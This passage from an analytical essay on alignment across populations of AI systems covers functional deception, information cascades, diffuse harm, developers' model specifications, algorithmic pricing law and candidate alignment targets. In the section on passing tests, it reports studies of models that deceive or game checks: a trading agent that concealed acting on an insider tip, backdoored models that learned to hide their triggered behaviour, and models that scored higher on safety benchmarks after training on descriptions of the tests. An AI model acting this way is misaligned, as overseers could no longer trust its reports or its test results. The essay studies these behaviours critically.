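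The simulated audience was somewhat realistic. When real people compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But neither audience had to use the product. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though nothing in the product description supported this. A real customer could return the case if it turned out to be made of something else.

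If false claims helped the winning pitches win, then training reinforced those claims because they misled people, which makes this functional deception. El and Zou don't quite establish that the false claims helped. They would need to compare pitches that differed only in the false claim, and Llama's social media posts show that the popular message isn't always the false one.

An intention is harder to find. Ward's test for intention is whether the model would have written something else if the customer had been certain to buy. A trained model would probably write the same pitch anyway, and would change only if somebody retrained it. Like the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss, it may have an intention only when considered together with the process that produced it. Sometimes the intention is much plainer. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of agents that evolve under competition,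 agents running Gemini explicitly decided to lie in 80% of turns, and agents running Qwen in 60%.

A false sales pitch is deception by a single system. An investigator can identify the message and the seller responsible for it, who may have broken the US ban on deceptive trade practices. But the cause is structural, because it lies in what buyers reward. A seller who merely keeps whichever model sells best could end up with a misleading one without wanting it, and a seller who insists on an honest model may lose customers to others. The experiment did not test this loss of customers, since each model competed only with its own drafts and no firm could go out of business.

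### Does every mistake become deception?

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception without requiring intention. On their account, something is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming, meaning that it exists because it misinforms. This condition is meant to keep the definition from covering every error, which they accept would make it useless.

Some capuchin monkeys deceive others by giving false alarm calls to scare them away from food. A monkey that gives the same call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator is only making a mistake. Honest alarm calls exist because they are usually right, so misinforming others is not their function.

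The same test works for language models. Suppose a model invents a reference to a scientific paper. If it did so because it reproduces its training data imperfectly, that is an error, and *AI Deception* likewise separates hallucinations from deception. But if people gave invented references higher marks during training because they looked convincing, the model makes them up partly because they fool people. The two references could be identical, so telling them apart requires knowing how the developers trained the model, which outsiders often don't know.

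The test also gives sensible results in the other cases. The copying agents are making an error, and a letter that no longer gives employers any information doesn't misinform them. The wider sense of deception therefore doesn't include everything that goes wrong.

Skyrms's own formula is more vulnerable to the objection. Fallis and Lewis describe an animal species with three equally common types of female. A female truthfully signals to a male that she belongs to one of two types. Her signal raises the probability of her real type from 1/3 to 1/2 and rules out the third type, but it also raises the probability of a wrong type from 1/3 to 1/2, which Skyrms counts as misinformation. Since the female gains from being vague and the male would have done better with full information, Skyrms has to call her signal deceptive, even though it is true and useful. Fallis and Lewis think he counts too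 many signals as misleading.

His definition is also too narrow because it requires the sender to benefit. Artiga and Paternotte point out that people tell white lies that help the listener and sometimes leave the liar worse off. These lies are clearly deceptive. For AI, it isn't obvious who the sender is, since a sales model gains nothing from a sale but the company that runs it does.

Despite these difficulties, a definition of deception that leaves out intention is practical. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses one because researchers haven't settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. A regulator who waited for them to settle it could do nothing about a model that reliably misleads buyers. But people usually blame deceivers, and functional deception can occur with no one to blame, as it does in fireflies. It therefore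 seems safer to say which sense is meant, so that a finding of functional deception doesn't sound like an accusation of lying.

### Passing a test without trying to

Alignment researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well during tests to protect aims that its overseers would otherwise remove. There is some evidence that single models can deceive strategically. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a model managing a stock portfolio under pressure received an insider tip. When it had to report to its manager, it sometimes reasoned that it couldn't admit to acting on the tip and made up another explanation. Starace and colleagues also discuss work in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a certain trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on examples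 meant to provoke the behaviour taught the models to hide it better.

A population of separately deployed systems can't be deceptively aligned in this sense, because it has no aims of its own to protect and no plan to pass a test. But its overseers can form much the same false belief, that something is safe because it passed.

Tested alone, each copying agent is honest, and its answer is right two times in three. A tester who assumed that 101 of them would work as independent checks would expect a wrong majority about once in 3,700 cases. If they answer one after another, they settle on the wrong answer one time in five, more than 700 times as often. A test of an AI system that writes job applications would be just as reassuring, because the letter is accurate and the user is happy with it. But the test leaves out how widespread use of the system changes the other applicants' letters.

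Better tests should help more with a population of agents than with a scheming model, because a scheming model may recognise a new test and adapt to it. The copying agents have no way to conceal what happens when somebody tests them together. The difficulty in testing them is mostly practical, since a tester has to guess how many systems people will deploy and for what purposes.

However, selection can produce something close to scheming. If developers release whichever model scores best on a safety test, they may be choosing the model that is best at passing tests. Großmann cites research in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A high score makes such a model look safer than it is, and developers profit from the score. That could be functional deception, even if the developers believe the results and the model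 has no plan.

### Honesty training and better channels

Honesty training makes most sense when a system has something to gain by misleading people. Sahbane and colleagues compared two methods in simple games. One trains an agent as though its signals couldn't affect what the other player does, which removes any reason to deceive. The other checks each new strategy during training and, if it is deceptive, keeps the last honest one. In one of the games, a war game, both methods produced an honest agent.

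The difference appeared in a second game, where one player knows a number and the other bets on it. The informed player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. An agent trained as though it had no influence learned nothing, because informing the other player was its only way to score. The agent whose strategies were checked learned to report the number truthfully. Checking every situation is feasible in a game this small but may not be in a real market.

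Attempts to reduce deception in language models have had mixed results. When *Evolving Deception* steered its evolving agents towards honesty, Qwen chose to stop deceiving about 90% of the time, but Kimi still chose deception about 30% of the time. Training against false statements also misses a lot of deception. Starace and colleagues describe a game character that deceived players with true but misleading statements in 95.8% of cases, and a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of these.

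A more truthful sales model would help buyers, but sellers who profit from the less truthful one need a reason to switch, such as a legal penalty. Model providers could also refuse to train models for some purposes. El and Zou tried to train a model on election messages through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. Such refusals also don't stop people from training open models on their own computers.

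Honesty training would not help the copying agents, because they are already honest. They need a way to publish their clues along with their choices. Later agents could then add up the clues, and those far down a long line would almost never choose wrongly.

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) show in *How fragile are information cascades?* that a line of agents who see only each other's choices can avoid getting stuck on a wrong choice if they occasionally ignore the others and rely on their own clue alone. The best policy is to do this with probability *c*/*t*, where *t* is the agent's position in the line and *c* is a constant, so the thousandth agent would ignore the others a tenth as often as the hundredth. The chance of error then keeps falling, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*.

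But in the example above, an agent that relies on its own clue is right 67% of the time, while one that copies an established line is right 80% of the time. An AI system that wants the best answer for its own user should therefore copy. Later users would benefit if it answered independently, but they have no way to pay for this, so the benefit is an externality, like those that cause market failure. To get a few independent answers, somebody would have to require them or pay for them.

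Independent checks have a similar drawback. Gradient Institute recommends combining human reviewers, fixed rules and AI models with different training, and suggests treating unanimous answers to unfamiliar questions as a warning sign. An organisation that follows this advice may lose some efficiency and consistency, and on most days it will see no benefit.

Employers have already begun to rely on applicants' past work instead. That is hard to fake with a language model, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Past work also can't help employers judge newcomers, and about a fifth of the applications in their post-ChatGPT data came from people who had never been hired on the site. An employer could give newcomers a short paid trial, but jobs drew an average of 63 applicants each, up from 29 before ChatGPT,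 so it could afford to try only a few.

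## Harmlessness: whether one system should refuse to add to a harm it barely affects

An honest letter or an accurate legal form can still add a little to a harm. Developers train AI systems to be harmless as well as honest, which mostly means declining a request when the likely harm outweighs the benefit. This rule is easy to apply when someone wants help building a bomb, but it is harder to say what "do no harm" requires of a system when its single action makes almost no difference. Philosophers have debated the same question about people for decades.

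### Torturers and chickens

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that turns up the current very slightly for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, and suggested that people can suffer harms too small for them to notice.

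*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) discusses a case with one victim and a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim can't tell whether 777 or 778 people have flipped their switches. Kagan finds it hard to believe that pain can increase when nobody can feel the increase. He also rejects dividing the harm equally among everyone who contributed. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, though four of them would have been enough. Under equal division, each is credited with five lives, so the unneeded fifth person should stay with the group instead of saving somebody else who will otherwise die.

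Kagan's own solution starts from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing that, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken's suffering. In general, if *n* acts together do an amount of good *g* and an amount of harm *B*, and one of them triggers all the harm but nobody knows which, the expected value of each act is

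(*g* − *B*)/*n*

The expected effect of one act is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good. Someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason not to act, even though the act will probably make no difference.

Kagan argues that the torture machine works the same way. The victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with every switch on, so some switch must change the report. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that pain may be too vague for this argument, because there may be no particular switch at which the victim begins to feel worse. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post that responds to Nefsky, says such cases are misdescribed, and that either many of the contributions each do a very small amount of harm or a few of them trigger a lot.

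Nefsky warns that if the argument from expected effects fails, morality would have no force in many cases where it should. She proposes that you can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Roughly, your act helps if the result could still fail to happen because too few people act that way. This would give an AI system a reason to refuse even if refusing changed nothing, but no way to weigh that reason against the user's needs.

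The earlier example of job applications resembles the torture machine case. An applicant with a tailored letter has an 80% chance of being capable. If an AI system tailors a letter for one more weak applicant among 1,000, that chance falls to 79.8%, and no employer would notice. It falls to 50% when every applicant has a tailored letter.

### One filing in a hundred

Other harms have clearer thresholds. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* describes a risk that AI will flood government agencies with more input than they can handle. Suppose an office falls another week behind each time AI systems submit another 100 filings, and each week's delay does 100 units of harm to the people waiting. If a system doesn't know how many filings have been submitted, its own filing has a 1 in 100 chance of causing another week's delay, so the expected harm of that filing is 1 unit.

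That isn't always a reason to refuse. A filing worth 3 to the user does more good than harm on average. One worth 0.5 does more harm than good, and 100 such filings would gain their users 50 and do 100 in harm to other people. A system that took the expected harm into account would make the same choices as a user who had to pay a charge of 1 per filing. But in the second case it would refuse something its user wants, so harmlessness and intent alignment would conflict.

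Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that expected consequences can't rescue the moral argument in this way because supply chains have slack. A shop throws out unsold chickens and its suppliers keep stock, so one purchase may be far less likely to affect a farm than the average effect per purchase suggests.

Offices have slack too. Suppose this one can handle 1,000 filings a month and falls a week behind only if it gets more. If the monthly total follows a bell curve with an average of 800 and a standard deviation of 50, one extra filing has about a 1 in 370,000 chance of causing the delay. Its expected harm is then about 0.0003, which almost any user's interests would outweigh. But if the average is 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 125 and the expected harm is 0.8, nearly as much as before.

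So Budolfson's objection is strong when an institution has spare capacity and weak when it is close to its limit. Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. Real shoppers have no such light, but an AI system could look up an office's waiting times before it files, and perhaps suggest that the user wait a month.

### Ten thousand copies

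Now suppose that, in the original example, one developer's model prepares 10,000 filings, which all go ahead because the developer trained the model to help with such requests. The office falls exactly 100 weeks behind, whatever the count was at the start, and the harm is 10,000 units. Whoever decided how the model responds therefore made a difference.

Anyone who already accepts Kagan's argument would expect this, since 10,000 filings with an expected harm of 1 each should do about 10,000 units of harm. Copying matters more when the office has spare capacity. Suppose the model adds 400 filings at the office that can handle 1,000 a month and normally gets 800. The total is around 1,200, so a delay is almost certain. Each of the 400 users can still truthfully say that their own filing didn't cause the delay, because the other 399 would have been enough, but the developer can't say that about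 all 400 together.

The duty therefore seems to belong mainly to the people who decide how to train and deploy the model. A copy of the model in a single conversation sees one user with a reasonable request. It doesn't know how many other copies are filing, so a refusal meant to offset their filings may come when the office isn't busy. The developer can count the filings, ask the office how it is coping, and change what every copy does. Under the negligence standard Großmann recommends, a developer who has seen the backlog grow has much less excuse than a user who has seen one form.

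This works only if one developer governs a large share of the filings. Suppose 40 developers each account for 10 of the extra 400. If one of them refuses, the total falls from about 1,200 to about 1,190, and the office still falls behind. About 20 would have to refuse to bring the total back to 1,000, and none has much reason to go first. The argument that one refusal makes no difference now applies to companies instead of users.

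### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The January 2026 version compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It asks the model to weigh harms rather than avoid all of them, and the factors it lists include how likely a harm is, how many people it affects, and what difference the model's own action makes. For a single filing these factors conflict, because the delay affects many people but the filing probably adds nothing to it.

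Askell and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment that resembles the argument about copies. Because so many people write to the model, they say, its decisions about how to respond "are more like policies than individual choices". It should imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and find the best reply to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, for example, the model should probably answer, because most senders are curious or worried about safety and the information is easy to find. It should refuse some other requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others.

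The exercise deals with people who have different intentions. With the filings, all 1,000 people may have good intentions, so the question is what happens if the model helps all of them. In the original example, the result is ten weeks of delay. Askell and colleagues reason this way about opinions. They note that the model talks with many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and they want it to avoid making people's views more alike. The same reasoning could apply to a public office, but a model would need figures that a conversation doesn't contain. They also want the model to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines, partly because the company can see patterns across many interactions.

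OpenAI's published rules leave a similar question open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that a model's behaviour alone can't mitigate every risk from AI. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. A filing has no foreseeable effect on the office if this means the consequences of a single reply, but the delay is easy to foresee if it means the consequences of everything the model does in a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

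### Refusing as one of many hands

Askell and colleagues ask the model to refuse to help someone seize power, even if the request comes from Anthropic and even though a single person's refusal might seem useless. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse such requests. They therefore want the model to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that a power grab requires.

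This kind of refusal has more effect when many copies of the same model are in use. A commander can replace one soldier who won't fire on protesters, but a model that refuses in one conversation will probably refuse in most others like it. A government that relied on that model would face something like its whole staff refusing at once, although it could switch to a more obedient model.

When harm is diffuse, there is usually no order that anyone could refuse. Askell and colleagues suggest judging the legitimacy of a bid for power by whether the process is fair, whether anything holds the powerful to account, and whether they act openly. The companies in Critch's production web might do badly on accountability, since regulators can't follow their transactions. But they gain their power largely by selling better and cheaper products, which is one of Askell and colleagues' examples of a fair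 process. An absolute rule also forbids the model to assist in an attempt to disempower most of humanity, but nobody in the production web is attempting that.

Askell and colleagues let the model give weight to protecting good social structures as well as to not damaging them, so it may still use its judgement. But it would be hard to say which invoice or delivery schedule it should refuse.

### What refusal costs

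A developer would be wrong to respond to all this by training its model to refuse anything that might add to a cumulative harm. Almost everything people do adds to some queue, and Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. If each of the 10,000 filings brings its user 3 units of benefit, refusing them all prevents 10,000 units of harm but loses 30,000 units of benefit. Some of the users may be appealing against a wrongly denied pension and have no money for a lawyer. If the developer is wrong about the backlog, every copy of the model repeats the mistake and turns people away for no reason.

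Users can also switch to a system that complies. Suppose the filings are worth only 0.5 each, so that refusing would be right if it stopped them all. If 80% of the users switch, the refusal prevents 2,000 filings and 20 weeks of delay. It avoids 2,000 units of harm and gives up 1,000 units of benefit, so it is still worthwhile, though less effective. But if the inconvenience of switching exceeds 0.125 units for each of the 8,000 people who leave, refusal does more harm than good. The developer also loses most of these customers, and the more it loses, the less effect its policy has next time.

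Often the model could do better than refuse by combining duplicate filings, leaving out padding, and making sure each form is complete. If that halves the time the office needs for each filing, 10,000 filings cause 50 weeks of delay instead of 100. Users have no reason to leave, so this prevents more delay than the refusal did. The office can also respond by hiring staff, charging a fee, or dealing with urgent cases first, and it has a better claim than a software company to decide whose filing can wait.

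### Who is responsible?

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say even in principle who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed, what they knew, and whether they were free to do otherwise, rather than putting all the blame on the person at the top or spreading it over everyone in the organisation.

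These criteria give fairly clear results for the filings. An individual user contributed very little, knew nothing about the backlog, and may have had no other way to claim what they were owed. The developer contributed a lot, could have known about the backlog, and could have chosen differently. A company that sells automatic filing to thousands of clients is in much the same position as the developer. Replacing 10,000 human clerks with copies of one model can therefore make it easier to identify who is responsible, because one training decision replaces 10,000 separate ones. With 40 developers, responsibility becomes hard to assign again, and the problem may be worse than in a government, where officials share an employer who can give them all new instructions.

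### Pricing software and the law

Courts and legislatures are already dealing with cases of this kind involving software that sets prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so it requires an agreement. If a petrol station raises its price and the one across the road matches it in response, drivers pay more but neither station has broken the law. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that this kind of parallel pricing is "not in itself unlawful", and in 2007 it ruled that a lawsuit needs facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

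A practical reason for the rule is that sellers have to watch each other's prices to compete, and a court could hardly order them to ignore those prices. Plaintiffs can still use indirect evidence of an agreement, such as a price rise that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The government, as quoted by Common Dreams, accused competing landlords of agreeing to share nonpublic information about their rents and lease terms with RealPage, which used it to train and run the software. The government could therefore point to agreements as well as parallel pricing, even if the landlords never spoke to each other.

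RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the company consented without going to trial or admitting anything. According to ProPublica, RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses landlords' nonpublic, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents, and to stop collecting such data through market surveys. The Justice Department said the company would accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the lawsuit against property management companies that had used its software.

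The case continued against others. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026), filed in March, lists the federal government and nine states as plaintiffs, and RealPage and seven property companies as defendants. By July the court had also issued a consent judgment covering one of those companies, the landlord LivCor (Mealey's, 2026). A Justice Department filing that month (2026) defines competitively sensitive information broadly, to include property-specific data that someone could reasonably use to work out current or future supply, demand or prices, even if only by combining data from several properties.

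Critics thought the settlement with RealPage was too weak. One of them, Hepner, told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. That is true if the landlords have agreed to follow the software. If each landlord independently buys a program that reads public listings, an agreement is much harder to show.

California and New York both changed their laws in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such a method in a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes further, treating landlords as colluding if they knowingly or recklessly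 set rents on the advice of software that gathers data from several landlords.

None of this clearly applies to the pricing agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, which saw only each other's posted prices and their own results. Under federal law they made no agreement. If both ran on the same model, they might count as a common pricing method in California, but a plaintiff would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion. Askell and colleagues give refusing to break antitrust law as an example of what a decent employee would do. A model that followed this example could therefore go on setting high prices.

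RealPage was a convenient target because so many landlords used its software, which put it in a position like that of the developer with 10,000 filings. A provider whose model set prices for most sellers in a market would be in a similar position, even without private data, and could train the model to compete harder. But the sellers would then earn less and have a good reason to switch providers.

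## What the alignment target could be

Neither the pricing market nor the economy of automated firms has a target that covers all its AI systems together. Researchers have suggested at least five answers to what that target should be: a measure of everyone's welfare, lasting human influence, a fair process, rules that let different agents coexist, or no fixed target at all. A target is useful only if people can state it before they know the outcome and can check whether a whole population of AI systems meets it.

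### A measure of everyone's welfare

The simplest target is for AI systems together to make people as well off as possible. Economists often judge taxes and markets by this standard. A government could choose an index of welfare in advance and check each year whether it has gone up.

Suppose both sellers in the market that Fish and colleagues used raise their price from the competitive 1.47 to 1.79, the average that the GPT-5.2 agents reached. By the standard formula for such markets, buyers lose about 29 per round and the sellers together gain about 21. The total falls by about 8, so the market has failed. But this sum treats money as equally valuable to everyone. If money were worth 1.4 times as much to the sellers as to the buyers, the higher price would count as an improvement.

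One way to avoid such comparisons is to ask people only how they rank the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this can't work as well as one would hope. A good rule for combining rankings should presumably meet four conditions:

- It accepts any rankings that people submit and turns them into one consistent ranking for the group.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, that option also ranks higher for the group.
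- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem says that with three or more options, no rule meets all four.

Majority voting breaks the first condition. Suppose a country must decide whether to ban automated firms, tax them or leave them alone. A third of the voters want a ban most, then a tax, then doing nothing. Another third want a tax most, then doing nothing, then a ban. The rest want to do nothing most, then a ban, then a tax. Two thirds then prefer a ban to a tax, two thirds prefer a tax to doing nothing, and two thirds prefer doing nothing to a ban. Whichever option the government chooses, two thirds of the voters prefer a different one.

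Giving options points by rank breaks the third condition. Suppose a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Three of five voters rank the options tax, ban, nothing, and the other two rank them ban, nothing, tax. The ban wins by 7 points to 6. If those two voters decide that doing nothing is worse than a tax, the tax wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether a ban is better than a tax.

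This also gives voters a reason to lie. If the two voters really prefer a tax to doing nothing, they can still get their ban by ranking the tax last. An AI system that fills in ballots for its user could easily find this strategy.

Majority voting gets around the theorem if the options lie on a scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. In the example, the last third of voters break this condition by preferring both extremes to the compromise. Another way around the theorem is to measure how strongly people feel, as in the 100-user example from the comparison with market failure, which subtracts one person's harm from another's gain. But then somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which the rankings were meant to avoid.

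Somebody also has to decide how much inequality matters. If automation gives one owner 1,000 units and takes 5 from each of 99 workers, the total rises by 505. Giving more weight to people who are badly off could make this count as a loss, but people disagree about the right weight. Großmann cites Baum and Slavkovik, who argue that combining preferences may just move such moral choices elsewhere.

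Arrow's theorem treats people's preferences as given. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) objects that a preference may reflect a value, an addiction, social pressure or a passing fad. For example, a user who wants meaningful connection might spend hours on a social network. The network counts this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. All of these figures may go up while the user gets less of the connection they wanted.

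Economists have tried to fix this by leaving out choices that people make while addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which choices to leave out, and preferences alone can't settle that. This seems right, but it is a bigger problem for an index meant to capture everything good than for a narrower one. A government can track hunger, illness and real income without a complete theory of value. But a narrow index would miss a lot, and in Critch's production web it would probably show excellent results for years.

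### Human influence that lasts

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment suggests a different target, which is for people to keep their influence over the economy, the state and culture. One could track labour's share of income, for example, or the share of important decisions that people make.

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, explain why wages alone would be too narrow a measure. They follow the sociologist Michael Mann in dividing social power into four kinds: economic, ideological, military and political. In the past, people who lost one kind could often push back with another. When the rich captured a government, for instance, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. AI could weaken citizens in all four at once, so a measure of influence should cover all four.

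Labour's share of income can also mislead as a measure of influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages rise from 60 to 600, so workers are better off by most measures of welfare, even though their smaller share counts as a loss of influence. If they also own most of the companies, they may not have lost influence.

Counting all human income doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores how that income is distributed. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects humanity's share to hold up even without wages, but that share would be 100% even if a dozen people owned everything. A better index would track the share of income going to everyone outside the richest tenth.

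Davidson also questions whether people should make the big decisions. He finds people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them make such decisions to letting a ten-year-old do it. He thinks well-aligned AI might do much better. In his view, decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, and not by who makes them. If the target were to have people make most decisions, a hospital would count as a failure for handing diagnosis to an AI that does it better than its doctors.

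The best reply is to measure whether people can take back decisions they have handed over. A patient who lets a surgeon operate keeps control of her life because she chose the surgeon and can ask for a second opinion, while someone under a legal guardian has lost control, however wise the guardian is. A government that uses an AI system to handle benefits could test this every year by changing the system's instructions, switching to another provider, and running the benefits office for a day without AI.

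This version lets people hand over a lot of work and still protects them if they were wrong about the AI. But it requires people to stay in practice, which Trivedi and colleagues' radiologists did not do. It also becomes less useful if people can no longer judge when to step in. They could ask a second AI system when to do so, but the protection would then depend partly on that system.

### A fair process

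In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. He argues that researchers need to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs can accept on reflection, and don't need to discover the true moral principles for AI. These fair principles might come from widely shared ideas about human rights, from asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or from a fair way of combining everyone's views.

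In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They think the targets "follow the user's intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and don't justify the system to the people it affects. Their account suits diffuse harm well because the buyers in the pricing market have a claim to fair treatment even though no AI system works for them.

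*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) looks for evidence of fair treatment in "a well-functioning sociotechnical system", which is vague. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offer a standard that is easier to check. They want to protect collective self-determination, their term for a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. They divide an institution's work into three stages: taking in what people want, turning this into decisions, and explaining those decisions so that people can challenge them. At each stage, one can ask whether the people affected had a real chance to be heard, whether what they said made a difference, and whether they can appeal.

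#### When cheap writing overwhelms an institution

AI especially threatens the first stage. Writing a public comment or an appeal used to take hours, so officials received few enough to read. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding the documents. The activists did this without AI, and with AI it is far easier.

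Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments a month and normally gets 800. AI brings in another 19,200, for a total of 20,000. If officials read 1,000 at random, they will see only about 40 of the original 800. A filter that keeps 90% of the original comments and 10% of the new ones still leaves 2,640, so officials would read about 270 of the originals. A stricter filter would also throw out more of the originals. Some of the new comments will come from people who had something to say but couldn't write well enough before.

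Checking that every comment comes from a real person helps only partly. Officials often take a careful, well-argued comment as a sign that its author knows or cares a lot about the subject. If everyone has an AI system write their comments, officials lose that sign, as employers did with job applications. This can happen even if no comment is false or harmful, so aligning each model better wouldn't prevent it.

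Agencies may respond with fees or complicated forms, which shut out people with less money and time. They may also use AI to sort the comments, but then sorting errors determine who gets heard. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* considers the objection that societies will adapt on their own, as they did to the printing press and the internet, and replies that they may now have years instead of decades to adapt.

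Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest first simulating a flood of AI-written comments to find out how many an agency can receive before it stops learning anything from them. They also recommend changing how people take part. On some platforms, people vote on short statements, and the software highlights those that opposing groups agree on. A randomly selected panel is even harder to flood, because nobody can nominate themselves.

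Taiwan's use of such a panel shows that a fair process can be fast. In 2024, after fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens favoured making platforms liable for such advertisements. A law followed, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year. The comparison has no control group, and Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the paper, is a former digital minister of Taiwan.

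#### Aligning the institutions too

Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, which they call "full-stack alignment". They point out that institutions can lose sight of shared goals. For example, political pressure leads schools to focus on test scores, parents compare schools by their scores, and then nobody discusses whether children are becoming creative or good citizens.

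Edelman and colleagues propose describing values in more detail than a ranking or a slogan can. In one method, an AI interviewer asks people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than recording "pro-life" or "pro-choice". People who disagree about abortion may agree on much of this. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also seems better suited to a conversation than to a market in which firms compete on price.

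Großmann finds a fair process more plausible as a target than a single correct set of values, but objects that people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair. They would, but agreeing on a process can be easier than agreeing on values. Citizens who disagree about taxes usually accept the result of an election, and someone who loses in court may still accept the court's authority. People can also judge a process before they know what it will decide, which an alignment target requires.

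A fair process can still produce a terrible result. Voters might approve the automated firms because goods are cheap and the danger is years away. Arrow's theorem also applies to any vote that combines rankings. This is less serious in practice than it sounds, because people can discuss the options, drop some of them, and vote again next year. But they must still be able to reverse the decision.

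### Rules that different agents can live with

Perhaps AI systems and people don't need shared values if they have rules that work without them. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones. They would ask which arrangements can last when everyone, human or artificial, keeps adapting to everyone else, as well as what people want. These arrangements can include competition.

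Joel Leibo, one of Trivedi's co-authors, worked with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and others on a 2022 simulation of how groups learn to follow and enforce rules. Software agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous but took effect so slowly that agents had trouble learning to avoid it. They did better in groups where agents punished one another for eating it, and better still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcement. The simulated world was small and artificial, but the result suggests that a population may have to learn to enforce rules in general before any one rule works.

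In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this way of thinking to "artificial commons", which are resources that AI agents share, such as computing power, public databases and open-source code. They propose testing a model inside an institution, under different rules and penalties, instead of testing it alone. They argue that penalties should be proportionate and reversible, and that agents and their owners need to understand them and accept them as legitimate. They also want a way to repair the damage.

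The 100-user example shows why. Suppose a rule forbids the harmful action, which gains a user 2.95, and an inspector catches 10% of those who break it. A fine of 30 costs a rule-breaker 3 on average, so everyone obeys. Now suppose the inspector also wrongly fines 5% of those who obey. Breaking the rule then adds only 1.5 to a user's expected fines, less than the 2.95 gained, so users would break it again. A fine of 60 would restore obedience, but unless somebody returned the money, wrongful fines would cost each user 3 on average, more than the 2 each loses with no rule.

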